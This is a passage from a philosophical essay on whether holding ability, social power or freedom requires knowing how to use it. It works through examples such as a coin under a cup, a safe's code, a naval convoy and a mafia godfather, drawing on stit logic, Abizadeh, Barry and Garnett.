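Moore (1985), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, used possible states to solve the problem. The phrase "dialing Smith's telephone number" picks out one action in a state where Smith's number is 221-1111 and another where it is 221-1112, while "dialing 221-1111" picks out the same action in every state. For Moore, a person knows what to do if her description of the action picks out the same action in every state compatible with what she knows. Eva knows that naming the side that is up would win,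 but this description picks out saying "heads" in H and saying "tails" in T, so she doesn't know what to do.

The same problem came up in stit theory, where the future branches into many possible histories and an action is the set of histories it leaves open. Saying "heads" in H and saying "heads" in T leave open different sets of histories, so they are different actions, and no action is available in both states. Horty and Pacuit (2017), in *Action Types in Stit Semantics*, avoid this problem by adding types of action. Both actions are of the type "saying heads", so the third condition can require that this type wins in every state Eva can't rule out.

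Horty and Pacuit introduced types because the simpler definitions seemed to fail. "She knows that it is possible for her to guarantee a win" is true both of Eva and of someone who has seen the coin, so it can't define the ability that only the second person has. "It is possible that she knows she is guaranteeing a win" was false of both in the models they considered, because agents in those models didn't know which move they were making.

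Duijf and colleagues reply that people who have chosen a move usually know which one they have chosen. If the model includes this knowledge, the second definition correctly applies to the person who has seen the coin and not to Eva. They prove that any model of Horty and Pacuit's kind can be turned into one that has no action types and in which the two accounts of epistemic ability agree, as long as the outcome isn't itself a matter of what someone knows. It is an open question whether their approach covers cases that Horty and Pacuit's can't. Duijf and colleagues' definition says that you have the epistemic ability to do something if it is possible that you knowingly do it.

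Kuncová and colleagues connect this work to computer science. Naumov and Tao had defined knowing how for systems that move from state to state as agents act. Kuncová and colleagues prove that every such system has a truth-preserving translation into a stit model with action types. They also show that their extended stit language can express things that Naumov and Tao's can't. In the translation, knowing how becomes Horty and Pacuit's epistemic ability, and having a winning action becomes causal ability. So philosophers and computer scientists had been studying the same concept. This is only weak evidence that it is the right concept for a theory of power, since both groups started from the third condition.

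### Lifting the cup

Now suppose that Eva is allowed to lift the cup before she answers. She doesn't know which answer would win if she gave it now, but she can follow the plan "lift the cup, then name the side that is up". This plan is uniform because she can tell the two states apart once she has lifted the cup, so she may give a different answer in each. The plan also wins in every state she can't rule out before lifting the cup, so she knows how to win in two steps, though not in one.

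Fervari and colleagues use the example of a doctor who wants to cure a patient's pain but doesn't know whether the patient has a certain allergy. If there is no allergy, pills will work and surgery isn't an option. If there is an allergy, surgery will work but pills may not. The doctor can test for the allergy and then choose. They say the doctor knows how to cure the pain even before testing. If no test were available, the doctor would know only that some treatment works.

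In general, by one of their axioms, someone who knows how to get into a position where she knows how to reach a goal already knows how to reach that goal. Her plan must be guaranteed to end after finitely many steps. Trying the codes in order would qualify if Ben had unlimited attempts at the safe. Picking codes at random, with repeats allowed, wouldn't qualify, because he might never pick the right one.

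Two people can be equally ignorant of how the coin lies and still differ in what they know how to do, because only one of them may lift the cup. McCarthy and Hayes worked through a similar example, in which two people don't know a telephone number but only one has a telephone book. Moore likewise says that someone who doesn't know a safe's combination can still open it if he has the combination on a piece of paper, since he can read it first.

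Seeing relevant evidence is not enough to learn from it. Moore's example is litmus paper, which turns red in an acid. A person who finds a red strip on a table learns nothing about the liquid beside it unless she knows that someone dipped the strip in that liquid and what the color means. Similarly, a lamp in Eva's room that came on whenever the coin was heads up would not help her until someone explained it.

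Eva must also know in advance that the inquiry would work. If the cup lifts off but she believes it is glued down, a plan that would work exists, but she doesn't know that it would. Similarly, Ben might overhear the code tomorrow, but this doesn't give him know-how today, because he can't rely on overhearing it. He might be able to rely on asking Ann for the code, if he knows that she would tell him.

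### The convoy

In *Intelligence in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Yuan (2019) apply the third condition directly to power. Their example is a simplified Battle of the Atlantic, in which a British convoy and a German submarine each choose one of three routes. Russian mines block route 1, but neither the British nor the Germans know which route is mined. British codebreakers learn that the submarine will take route 2. Route 3 is then safe, but the British can't rule out that the mines are on route 3, in which case the convoy would have to take route 1. They know they have a strategy that would save the convoy, but they don't know which one it is.

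Marc Pauly introduced a logical operator for what a coalition has the power to achieve. Naumov and Yuan, following several recent papers, restrict it to strategies the coalition knows how to use, so on their account the British don't have the power to save the convoy.

They adopt this rule without much argument, but it suits an admiral who must pick a route tonight, since he gains nothing from the fact that one route is safe. It suits a German commander less well. If all three routes were mined, he could stop worrying about the convoy. With one route safe, the British may pick it by chance or learn where the mines are before they sail. A logic in which power always requires know-how treats these two situations alike unless it brings in someone else who knows where the mines are. Kuncová and colleagues keep separate operators for having a winning action and for knowing how to win, so they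 can describe the difference directly. That seems to me the better choice for a theory of power, because people on both sides need to know about the gap between the two.

### Half a code each

In Naumov and Yuan's model, the British and Russians together have the power to save the convoy. The Russians do nothing that affects the convoy, but they know where they laid the mines. The group has *distributed knowledge*, which is what its members would know if they pooled all their information. The group can rule out a state if at least one member can.

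Suppose Finn knows the first three digits of a safe's six-digit code and Gail knows the last three. Each is left with a list of 1,000 possible codes, but only one code is on both lists. If they pool their knowledge, they know how to open the safe, though neither does alone.

Whether they need to talk depends on who presses the keys. If Finn enters the first half and Gail the second, each can enter the digits he or she knows. This joint plan is uniform for both and works whatever the code is, so they only need to agree on it beforehand. If Gail has to enter all six digits, she needs to hear from Finn first. Under the definition based on distributed knowledge, they have the power either way, even if Finn is abroad and has never heard of Gail. The definition therefore overstates what a group can do when its members can't communicate.

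Stricter definitions require a team to know that its strategy would win. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic Games with Epistemic Temporal Goals* (2020) distinguishes a team whose strategy would in fact win from one whose members all know that it would. It also considers *common knowledge*, where everyone knows that the strategy wins, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. *A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information* (2020) compares these readings using two people trying to get to the same meeting. One doesn't know whether she is in Paris or London, and the other doesn't know whether it is winter or summer, so each lacks a different fact needed to work out the time.

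Pooling knowledge doesn't help if nobody in the group has the missing fact. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings*, imagine Luther and Benji trying to defuse two linked bombs, L and B, by each cutting a wire at the same moment. For each bomb, the red wire is right if their colleague Ethan has activated that bomb's fail-safe, and the green wire is right if he has activated only the other bomb's. Their radios have failed. Ethan has activated only B's fail-safe, but Luther and Benji both cut red, and L goes off. They couldn't have learned which wires to cut by talking to each other, because only Ethan knew which fail-safe he had activated.

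In a second version of the story, Luther finds out what Ethan did. Luther is secretly working for the terrorists, so he still cuts the red wire. The wire and the explosion are the same as before, but this time he sets off the bomb knowingly.

### Agents who overlook nothing

These logics work well for describing an agent who is missing facts, but much less well for one who has all the facts and can't work out what follows from them.

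In chess, both players can see the whole board, so each can rule out every state but the actual one. The three conditions are then equivalent. Jamroga and colleagues note that objective and subjective ability coincide in positions that an agent can tell apart from all others. Mathematically, either White can force a win, Black can, or both can force at least a draw. So a beginner who has just learned the rules counts as knowing how to force the best result that her position allows. Yet nobody has computed a strategy that does this from the start of the game, or found out which of the three possibilities is true.

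The problem comes from defining knowledge as truth in every state that the agent can't rule out. Anything that follows from what she knows is also true in all those states, so by this definition she knows it too. Suppose the owner changes the safe's code and leaves Ben a note saying that the new code is the smaller prime factor of a certain twelve-digit number. Only one code fits the note, so by the third condition Ben knows how to open the safe as soon as he has read the note, even if he has only a pencil and ten minutes to factor the number.

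Moore acknowledged that he assumed agents draw every valid inference from what they know, and compared the assumption to leaving out friction in physics. He also pointed to work by his colleague Kurt Konolige, who gave each agent a stock of beliefs and a procedure that derives some, but not necessarily all, of their consequences. Such an agent would know the new code only if its procedure found the factor.

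McCarthy and Hayes had already separated two parts of intelligence: representing the world so that the solution to a problem follows from the facts, and finding that solution. They limited their paper to the first. The third condition has the same limit, because it tests whether an agent's information is sufficient, not whether she could use it to find the move. This hardly matters for the coin, where there is almost nothing to work out, but it matters a great deal for chess. The problem is even worse for some games. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic Games with Epistemic Temporal Goals* cites a proof that, even for teams of two, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the team has a winning strategy.

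These logics rule out Cara's unrecognized ability. In the logic of Fervari and colleagues, anyone who knows how to do something knows that she knows how, and anyone who doesn't know how knows that she doesn't. Cara would have to be like either Ann or Ben, who are both right about whether they know the code. Moore rejects the second principle for ordinary knowledge, because someone with a false belief usually thinks she knows what she believes, though she doesn't. He keeps the first principle, so Cara still couldn't know the code without knowing that she knew it.

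Dan is also difficult to represent because his problem is unawareness, and these models represent ignorance as having too many states left. We could give him one state in which the panel is a safe and another in which it is a thermostat. He would then fail even the second condition, since no sequence of keys opens a thermostat, but he would be uncertain about the panel rather than unaware. To represent unawareness, a logician would have to add to the model a list of the moves and possibilities each agent has thought of, and count only the strategies that stay within that list. Information helps Ben by removing states from his model, but Dan's model needs this addition first.

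## Must the holder of social power know how to use it?

The logics of ability describe an agent and the moves open to her. Social power is power that people have over and through one another, so other people may act for the agent and sometimes supply the knowledge too. Suppose the safe has, instead of a keypad, a guard who will open it for anyone who mentions a certain name. Ann knows the name. Ben doesn't, but he could pronounce it as well as she could, so he still has the causal ability to get the safe opened. Whether this gives him power over the guard depends on what a theory requires of the holder's mind, and the main theories differ on this.

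### Wanting and getting

In *Toward a theory of social power*, Goldman (1972) wanted a framework precise enough for political questions, such as how far a "power elite" dominates a country. On his account, roughly, an agent has power over an outcome when it would happen if she wanted it to.

This condition doesn't mention knowledge, but a false belief can still make someone fail it. Abizadeh discusses Goldman's example of a farmer with a rainmaking machine. Suppose the machine has two levers. The green one makes rain and the red one shuts the machine down for the day, but the farmer believes the red one makes rain. When she wants rain on a dry day, she pulls the red lever and gets none. By Goldman's condition she has no power to make it rain, although the green lever is within reach. Ben is in the same position with the guard, since wanting the safe open would only lead him to guess names.

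Goldman's condition requires that the agent's beliefs lead her from wanting an outcome to an act that achieves it, but those beliefs don't have to be true. If the farmer thinks that the green lever summons a rain god, she still gets rain whenever she wants it. The agent doesn't need knowledge either. As with the conditional analysis of "can", a lucky habit is enough. If Ben always guesses his mother's name first, and the guard happens to be waiting for that name, Ben has the power.

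In an example from Abizadeh, learning one fact determines whether a master exercises power over how his slave fares. A household god has arranged things so that whenever the master sets out to treat her badly, he ends up treating her well, and vice versa. He never gets the result he wants, so he never exercises power over how she fares. Once he learns of the arrangement, he sets out to do the opposite of what he wants and gets the result he wants every time. The same acts were open to him before, and he has gained only the knowledge of their effects.

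In his classic book *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), the political theorist Peter Morriss defines power as an ability to effect outcomes, which means accomplishing them and not just influencing them. This definition alone doesn't settle whether the holder must know which act to perform. Morriss also separates *ability*, which is what a person could do in suitable circumstances, from *ableness*, which is what she can do in her actual circumstances. The political scientist Keith Dowding calls the distinction important, but it leaves open whether Ben has the ability. He has it, and lacks only the ableness, if not knowing the name is a fact about his circumstances, but he lacks both if it is a fact about Ben himself.

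Braham (2004), in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, builds on Morriss's definition and makes two claims that are hard to reconcile in Ben's case. One is that a person who has the power to get something would succeed if she wanted it. Ben probably wouldn't succeed, so by this claim he probably lacks the power.

The other claim, from an essay Braham wrote with Manfred Holler, is that power lies only in the *game form*, a description of the players, their available strategies and the outcome of every combination of strategies, but not the players' preferences. Ben's power then depends on how we write the description. If the name is part of the rules, one of Ben's strategies always opens the safe, so he has the power. If the owner is a player who picks the name in secret, none of Ben's strategies works against every name the owner might have picked, so he doesn't have it. The literature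 Braham is writing for is mostly about voting, where the choice of description hardly matters because a committee member who wants a motion to pass knows to vote yes.

### Intended effects

Rainer Forst, a critical theorist, holds that one person has power over another if she can get him to think or act differently by changing what he takes to be reasons for doing so. Gilabert, in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, quotes a fuller version in which the result must also match the power-holder's intentions and not be a mere side effect. Besch (2021), in *Is Power Noumenal in Nature?*, quotes Forst's explanation that without the intention "one could only speak of an effect and not of power".

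Forst requires more of the person subject to power than of its holder. In Besch's reconstruction, the holder only has to intend the result, while the person subject to power has to accept something as a good enough reason to act and be aware of accepting it. That reason can be a threat, as when a gunman makes his victim hand over a wallet.

Suppose Ben greets a friend by name in the lobby, and the name happens to be the one the guard is listening for. The guard opens the safe. Ben did not intend this, so for Forst it is an effect and not power. Now suppose Ben is guessing names and hits on the right one. He gets the result he intended, as Ann would. Both satisfy the condition about intentions, so if Ann has a power that Ben lacks, the difference must lie in the capacity to get the guard to open the safe. Forst's definition uses the word "capacity" but does not specify whether it covers someone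 who would have to guess.

Gilabert thinks Forst's account is too narrow because it leaves out brute force. A dictator who locks up a dissident has power over him, whatever the dissident accepts as a reason. Gilabert defines an agent's power over an outcome as the extent to which she can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. He adds in a note that her choices and intentions needn't be conscious, so a person may wield power unconsciously. An example would be a manager who unknowingly keeps giving the best projects to people who remind her of herself.

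The manager doesn't know what she is aiming at, but her choices still bring it about, whereas Ben knows what he is aiming at but not how to get it. Accepting that power can be unconscious therefore gives us no reason to think that Ben has it.

The word "whether" in Gilabert's definition matters more to Ben's case. To determine whether the safe opens, Ben would need to be able to make sure that it opens and also to make sure that it stays shut. He can keep it shut by staying quiet, but he can't make sure that it opens. Gilabert allows for degrees of power, since two contestants may both be able to win while one is more likely to. On this view, Ben has a little power over the guard, and he gains more with every name he can rule out.

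Gilabert also lists knowledge among the resources of power, along with prestige, money and the tools of violence. On this view, Ben would gain a resource if he overheard the name in a corridor, just as he would if he found a key. This seems right in the guard's case. But a resource is something a person uses, and some people get what they want without using anything.

### Three tests

Abizadeh divides the mental requirements for holding power into three tests. The *welcome test* requires the agent to favor the outcome. For a past outcome, we ask whether she did favor it, and for a possible future one we ask, as Goldman does, whether it would come about if she favored it. In a case Abizadeh takes from Morriss, a man pulls out his wallet to give to a beggar, and a thief sees it and robs him. The man helped cause the robbery, but he didn't exercise power over the thief, because he didn't want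 to be robbed. An undercover police officer who showed his wallet to draw out a known mugger would have exercised power.

The *intentional action test* requires the outcome to result from something the agent does intentionally. The *linkage test* requires that she act partly because she favors the outcome. Power that works through a person's actions, which Abizadeh calls *agential power*, must pass all three tests.

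None of them requires the agent to intend the outcome. Abizadeh describes a film mogul who uses his hold over women's careers to coerce them into sex. Women in the industry come to fear him and so defer to his artistic judgment on set. He didn't intend this deference, but he likes it, out of the same general wish to subordinate women that drives the coercion. Abizadeh counts the deference as something the mogul brought about by exercising power. The mogul's crimes also cause his imprisonment, but that doesn't count because he never favored it.

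Abizadeh's prime minister knows even less about what she is doing. She can't reliably predict any of the results of her decisions and may not care which come about. Abizadeh says it would be absurd to conclude that she has no power. He suggests that she favors being the one through whom things happen, and so favors the results as a whole, whatever they are.

The prime minister certainly has the power to make a large difference to the country. But suppose she wanted to lower unemployment and didn't know which policy would do it. By the forward-looking welcome test, she wouldn't have the power to lower unemployment, even if one of the bills on her desk would do it. In this respect she is in Ben's position. An agent can exercise great power without knowing what its effects will be, and still lack the power to get any particular thing she wants.

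Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, also defend this blind kind of power. They ask, "Is one's power confined to the range of one's knowledge and foresight?" and answer no. In their view, investors exercise power when their decisions put people they have never heard of out of work, and officials exercise it when they follow a procedure without foreseeing its effects. Ben's case is different because he doesn't know which act will do what he wants, while the investors and officials don't know what their acts will do to others. Someone could therefore agree with Lukes and Haglund about the investors and still deny that Ben has power over the guard.

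Ben's lucky guess is an awkward case for the three tests. Looking back, he passes them all. He wanted the safe open, he said the name intentionally, and he said it because he wanted the safe open. He fails only when we look ahead, because on most occasions his wanting the safe open would not lead to its opening.

Abizadeh's simplest example, an assassin who alone can reach a certain victim, helps explain why the forward-looking version matters. The assassin has power because, if she favored the victim's death, she would act and the victim would die, and because her act would be both necessary and sufficient for the death. Ben has available an act that would be sufficient for the result, but wanting the result wouldn't lead him to perform it. Abizadeh's account therefore requires more than causal ability, although it doesn't explicitly require the holder to know anything.

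### The godfather and the officer

Some outcomes pass only the welcome test. Abizadeh calls the power to get them *elicitory power*, because the agent elicits the outcome from other people without intentionally doing anything to produce it. His main example is a mafia godfather whose henchmen understand his aims so well that they carry out his wishes before he voices them. A police officer is building a case against the godfather, who doesn't know of the threat but would want the officer dead if he did. The henchmen kill the officer without telling the godfather.

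The godfather has done nothing, so the killing fails the intentional action test. Abizadeh still counts it as a result of the godfather's power, because it serves his aims and what the henchmen do depends on what he wants. If he had preferred to bribe policemen, they would have offered a bribe. Other mafiosi would envy him because they have to plead, bribe and check the details themselves.

The godfather was unaware of the threat, so he can't have favored the killing in the ordinary way. Abizadeh relies instead on what he would have wanted if he had been informed. But if Ben were informed, he would say the right name. If we may assume knowledge the godfather lacked, why not also assume knowledge Ben lacks and conclude that he has power over the guard?

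The difference is that nobody has to inform the godfather for the officer to die. His henchmen know who the officer is, what he threatens and how to kill him, and they act on this knowledge for the godfather's sake. In Ben's case, nobody who knows the name is disposed to use it for him. If Ben had a devoted assistant who knew the name and went to the guard whenever she thought he wanted something from the safe, he would have elicitory power to get the safe opened, even if he learned nothing himself. So on Abizadeh's account, someone has to know how to bring about the outcome, but it needn't be the person who has the power.

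The godfather's power therefore depends on how well his henchmen understand him. If they misjudge him and kill a man he would have spared, the killing doesn't follow his preferences and isn't a product of his power over them in this sense. Unlike the farmer, who lost her power because she was wrong about the levers, the godfather can lose his through his henchmen's mistakes about him.

The godfather's power might still depend on ordinary agential power, since the henchmen may obey because he has killed disloyal men before or would kill them now. Abizadeh accepts that the godfather's power is agential if he has a standing intention to punish failure. But a boss might be disposed to take revenge without ever having formed such an intention, and the henchmen would serve him just as well if they falsely believed he could take revenge.

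Abizadeh then removes the threat of punishment. In one version, the godfather is a figurehead, and his men know he can't punish anyone. They serve him because rival gangs would destroy them if he fell, and because guessing what he wants is a convenient way to coordinate. In another version, he is old and bedridden, with no rivals left, and his men serve him because they can't imagine another life. In both versions, what the men do still depends on what he wants.

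Abizadeh also describes a charismatic prophet whose admirers fulfill her wishes before she is conscious of having them. She does not yet know even what she wants, so only her admirers have the knowledge that her power requires.

### Power or luck

The political theorist Brian Barry thought that theorists should not credit people with power when they are merely "the passive beneficiaries of the activities of others", and Dowding agrees. Neither was writing about the godfather, but their general objection to passive power applies to him, because having such henchmen is luck rather than power.

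Lukes and Haglund set out the definitions behind the objection. For Barry, *luck* is how likely you are to get your way if you make no effort, and *decisiveness* is how much your chances improve when you do make one. So

probability of success if you try = luck + decisiveness.

An actor has more power the more opposition he could overcome if he tried. If Mexico's interests tend to be closer to those of the United States than Costa Rica's are, Mexico will get its way more often than Costa Rica, but that makes Mexico luckier rather than more powerful.

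Suppose that there are a thousand names the guard might be waiting for, and that he never opens the safe unprompted. Ann and Ben both have a luck of 0. Ann's decisiveness is 1, but Ben's ignorance lowers his to 0.001. For the godfather with perfect henchmen, luck is close to 1, so trying can add almost nothing. He would be more decisive if his henchmen were worse at guessing. This seems a strange result for a measure of power, but Barry can reply that his measure also covers cases in which the henchmen resist, and a boss who could force them to obey would still have plenty of power.

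Dowding extends Barry's idea to *systematic luck*, in which people regularly get what they want without having to act because of their position in society. His example is capitalists in a capitalist democracy. He argues that, unlike the powerful, people who are only systematically lucky could not respond if someone challenged their interests. By this standard, the vengeful godfather has power that he happens not to be using, but the figurehead and the bedridden godfather have none.

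Abizadeh replies that luck doesn't depend on what a person wants. If your neighbor happens to splash water on your dry garden, you benefit, but she would have splashed it whatever you wanted. Even a steady benefit may not be power. A city with a water system that needs no upkeep gives you clean water every day, but you would still get water if you came to prefer kombucha. The bedridden godfather is different because his men would act differently if his preferences changed.

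Abizadeh holds the henchmen's loyalty fixed and varies what the godfather wants, while Dowding varies what the other people want and asks whether the godfather could still get his way. The bedridden godfather passes Abizadeh's test and fails Dowding's. Failing Dowding's test shows that his power would not survive a mutiny, but that seems a poor reason to deny that he has power today. Generals have power, and they would fail the same test, since they could not get their way if all their soldiers stopped obeying.

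The reply works less well in Abizadeh's most extreme case. A small business owner wants low taxes but can't move his firm because of family responsibilities. Hundreds of similar owners can move, so the government keeps taxes low to stop them from leaving. If economic changes led all these owners to prefer higher taxes and better schools, the government would provide those. Abizadeh concludes that the immobile owner has power too, because what he gets varies with what he wants, although his wants don't cause it.

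But if the owner alone changed his mind, nothing would happen. Braham mentions a slave whose preferences perfectly track his master's. The slave always gets what he wants, yet Braham says he may be entirely powerless. What the slave gets also varies with what he wants, because his wants follow his master's. Abizadeh could point out that the owner's wants come from his position as a capitalist, which he shares with the people who matter to the government. That explains why the owner reliably gets what he wants, but not why this counts as power. The godfather's power can be explained without this part of the theory, because his preferences do help cause what his henchmen do.

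Another objection to "systematic luck", from Lukes and Haglund, is that calling an advantage luck ends the search for an explanation, even though the unequal positions that produce the advantage came from past political choices. A person may be lucky to hold a powerful position, but this doesn't make the position less powerful.

This dispute is about whether a person with power has to do anything, and the godfather's ignorance has very little to do with it. Suppose he had read about the officer in the newspaper, wished him dead and said nothing, and the henchmen had then acted on their own. Barry and Dowding's objection would still apply, and so would Abizadeh's reply.

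### What the ascription is for

Perhaps a theory of power doesn't need a single verdict on Ben. As Abizadeh explains, Morriss holds that the concept of power serves a practical purpose (working out how to fulfill our aims), a moral one (assigning responsibility and blame) and an evaluative one (appraising social arrangements). If each purpose called for one kind of ability, we could settle the disagreement by saying which kind we meant.

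For the practical purpose, which kind of ability matters depends largely on who is asking. When Ben is deciding what to do this afternoon, it doesn't help him that some name would work, because he doesn't know which one. He needs epistemic ability, and he doesn't have it. Someone who wants the safe open and doesn't know the name should look for Ann. But someone who knows the name and can't go in person could send either of them, since telling Ben the name takes a second, so only Ben's causal ability matters to that person. The owner of the safe, as before, has to worry about both Ann and Ben.

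Abizadeh adds that it can be useful to influence people whose power is passive. Someone who wanted to protect the police officer could try to change the godfather's general attitude to killing policemen. If the henchmen noticed the change, the officer would be safer, even though the godfather had never heard of the threat and had given no order. A practical list of powerful people should therefore include the godfather despite his ignorance.

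Blame seems to favor epistemic ability. As in Schwarz's case of the preventable tragedy, we would blame Ann for leaving the safe shut, but not Ben (though he might be at fault for not finding out). But we can explain this verdict either by saying that Ben lacked the power to get the safe opened, or by saying that he had the power and his ignorance excuses him, as it excuses people in many other cases. Abizadeh himself counts ignorance among the standard excuses. Ben escapes blame on both explanations, so the moral purpose requires us to take knowledge into account somewhere, but not necessarily in the definition of power.

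The godfather's case complicates this, because Abizadeh thinks his ignorance doesn't fully excuse him. We resent friends for forgetting an important day or showing contempt, even when they didn't choose to. Abizadeh thinks this is because we hold people responsible for attitudes that are sensitive to their own judgments. The godfather's readiness to have policemen killed is such an attitude, and it contributed to this policeman's death. Abizadeh suggests that people with this sort of power may owe an apology, compensation or steps to prevent a repetition. He doubts that the state is entitled to punish them, because they made no choice.

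To appraise a social arrangement, we often need to consider both what people know how to do and what they could do if they knew how. Suppose a city lets any tenant block a rent increase by sending a particular form to a particular office, but most tenants know only that a procedure exists, not which form to send. To judge how well tenants are protected, we should count only those who know which form to send. But to see what has gone wrong, we also need to know that the others could block the increase by sending the same form. That means the city needs a leaflet, not a new law. Braham defines *freedom* as being unprevented from doing something and power as the ability to force the outcome. In his terms, the tenants who don't know which form to send are free to send the right one, but if ignorance counts as limiting power, they lack the power to stop the increase.

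Some arrangements protect people who know nothing about them. Abizadeh imagines a society with an effective norm that bystanders help anyone in danger. Everyone there has what he calls the structural power to get such help, whatever they do. A visitor who faints in the street would have this power too, although she has never heard of the norm and cannot learn of it while unconscious. Anyone appraising that society would want to count her as better placed than a visitor who faints where there is no such norm.

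The purposes therefore don't match the two abilities. Even within the practical purpose, Ben's causal ability is worthless to Ben, sufficient for someone who can tell him the name, and worrying for the owner. The difference depends on who has the missing information and whether it could reach Ben in time. So sorting ascriptions of power by purpose turns the dispute about Ben into one about how much learning, and how much help from others, we should allow for when we say what he can do.

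It also leaves some disagreements unresolved. Barry, Dowding and Abizadeh all appraise who holds power in a society, yet they still disagree about people who benefit without acting. Lukes and Haglund would add that the choice between a wide and a narrow concept is never neutral, since a narrow one keeps certain questions from being asked. Gilabert prefers a broad definition for a similar reason, so that people can argue about who has power instead of settling it by definition. But a broad definition can also count people who don't know how to use their power. On the causal reading, everyone who can speak has power over the guard, so the owner would still have to find out who knew the name.

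## Can a person or group have a power it does not know it has?

Ben's problem at the safe is that he lacks a fact, but Cara and Dan have a different problem. Cara wrongly thinks she has forgotten the code, and Dan doesn't know that the panel is a safe. Dan didn't know the code in the original example either, but suppose the owner once told him the six digits and he still remembers them. Cara and Dan can then both produce the right digits and press the right keys, but they don't realize that they could open this safe.

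A public defibrillator gives spoken instructions at every step, so most adults could use one on a person whose heart has stopped. But a bystander who assumes that only trained staff can use it will leave it on the wall.

### Trying and wanting

The argument that Cara has the power is that she would open the safe if she tried. When she does try, she will say that she could have opened it all along, and she seems to be right. If she had the power only while she believed she had it, then, oddly, her belief that she can't open the safe would be true for as long as she held it, and nobody could underestimate their own powers. A defender of the recognition answer can reply that Cara is wrong about her memory rather than her power. But the defender then concedes that she has something she doesn't know about, and that it is enough to open the safe.

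The argument that Cara lacks the power is that if someone offered her a fortune to open the safe, she would say that she can't and go home. She therefore fails Goldman's condition, which is about what would happen if she wanted the outcome. Conditions based on wanting and on trying gave the same result for Ben, but they give different results for Cara, because wanting the safe open doesn't make her try.

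How much the answers differ depends on how firmly Cara holds her belief. People sometimes try things they think are hopeless. She might press whatever digits came to mind to show a friend that she had forgotten the code, and the safe would open. If she wanted it open badly enough, she might try for that reason alone.

Wanting badly to open the safe wouldn't help Dan, who would look for it behind the pictures and under the carpet. In his case, "if he tried" is ambiguous. If it means pressing 170492 on the panel, he would succeed. If it means setting out to open the safe, he would succeed only if he came to suspect the panel. Cara could succeed with the beliefs she has now, but Dan has to learn something first.

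### A missing power or an unused one?

A person may have the power to take an option he is unaware of. The argument that he lacks this power because he is unaware of the option resembles an argument about risk that Greenberg (2024), in *Could've known better*, finds fallacious. Philosophers of law ask whether someone could have taken precautions against a risk he was unaware of. Taking precautions against a risk involves being aware of it, so nobody can both take precautions against a risk and be unaware of it. But it doesn't follow that someone who is unaware of the risk is unable to take precautions. If P is taking precautions, U is being unaware, and ◇ means "is able to", then ¬◇(P ∧ U) is true, but it doesn't imply U → ¬◇P.

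A parallel argument shows the inference is bad. Nobody can take precautions while deliberately taking none, but a person who deliberately takes none could have taken some. Greenberg also describes someone too engrossed in television to work out what the smell from the kitchen means, so his dinner burns and ruins a pan. He could have saved the pan, because he could have worked out what the smell meant. Similarly, we say a person can leave the house even though she hasn't opened the front door yet, because she can open it.

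The same reasoning applies to the safe. Dan can't deliberately open the safe while he doesn't know it is there, but he may still have the ability to open it if he can look at the panel more closely and work out what it is. Cara may have the ability if she can overcome her doubt. Their failure to recognize their power would then explain why they don't use it, much as Mill's principles explained why he didn't use his.

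Someone might reply that Dan has only the general ability, because the opportunity he needs now includes being aware of the safe. Greenberg answers with the example of a tennis player on holiday whose friend suggests a game, and who doesn't know that his racket is in his luggage. If his wife told him she had packed it and he wasn't listening, he still had the opportunity to play. But if she had hidden a new racket there as a surprise, and he had no reason to look, he didn't have the opportunity. On this view, a person can have the opportunity to take an option he is unaware of, but not one he is in no position to know about.

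This view falls between the causal answer and the recognition answer, since the agent needn't know about the option but must be able to find out. It is also a weaker requirement than epistemic ability, which required Eva to know in advance that lifting the cup would show her the coin. It suits questions about blame, which are Greenberg's concern, but it would mislead the owner of the safe. Suppose a doctor has assured Cara that her memory of the code is gone for good. She has no reason to test it and is arguably in no position to know that she still has it, but she would still open the safe if someone dared her to try.

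### The unlocked room

In a passage that Peped's *Extract 2* reprints, the philosopher John Locke imagines that others carry a sleeping man into a room and lock him in with someone he has been longing to see. The man wakes, is delighted with the company and stays willingly. Locke says that the man's stay is voluntary, but he isn't free to leave.

Suppose a second man wakes up in a room with someone he can't stand. The door is unlocked, but he believes it is locked, so he sits there all evening. Schwarz's Dotty was in nearly the same situation. On the usual reading of Locke, a person is free to do something when he is able to do it if he chooses to and able not to do it if he chooses not to. The second man meets both conditions, so he is free to leave, even though he doesn't know it.

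The first man may well believe that he could leave, but his door is still locked. The second man's door is unlocked whatever he believes. This doesn't quite settle whether he has the power to leave, because power might also require knowing that the door is unlocked. Still, if a fire broke out, he would probably try the door and escape, while the first man would be trapped.

Garnett (2007), in *Ignorance, Incompetence and the Concept of Liberty*, argues that ignorance limits freedom. A simple version of the kind of account he favors applies the conditional analysis of "can" to freedom: a person is at liberty to do something if and only if he would do it if he tried. In Garnett's example, a prisoner's cell has a seven-digit combination lock. The prisoner is in Ben's position, so by this rule he is at liberty to press the right digits but not to open the lock.

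The man in the unlocked room, by contrast, would get out if he tried the door. Under this rule, he can be at liberty to leave without knowing that he can, whereas the prisoner lacks that liberty because he doesn't know how to leave. But the result depends on how the man in the unlocked room would try to get out. If he were so sure the door was locked that he would attack the barred window instead, the rule would imply that he isn't at liberty to walk out of an unlocked room.

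The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* explains that theorists of negative freedom, by contrast, are mainly interested in how far other people or groups interfere with a person. A man who simply assumes that the door is locked has suffered no interference. But if a jailer told him it was locked, the jailer may have made him less free. Garnett reports that most of these theorists, including the political philosopher Ian Carter, count ignorance as an obstacle to freedom when other people are responsible for it in the right way.

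That rule doesn't carry over to power, though it may be a good one for freedom. Huseynli (2023), in *Bivalent Social Freedom*, a doctoral thesis that Carter supervised, follows Morriss in treating ability as a relation between a person and an action, while freedom also involves an obstacle. A driver can't get through whether strikers or a landslide have blocked the road, but on this view only the strikers make her unfree. Similarly, the man in the unlocked room has the same abilities whether he was deceived or made the mistake himself, so if his false belief takes away his power to leave, it does so in both cases.

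Huseynli also defends Carter against Garnett's combination lock example, arguing that the prisoner is free to open the lock because nobody prevents him from pressing the right digits. Huseynli thinks this sounds wrong only because the example leaves out how likely the prisoner is to press them. With seven digits and one attempt, the prisoner has one chance in ten million.

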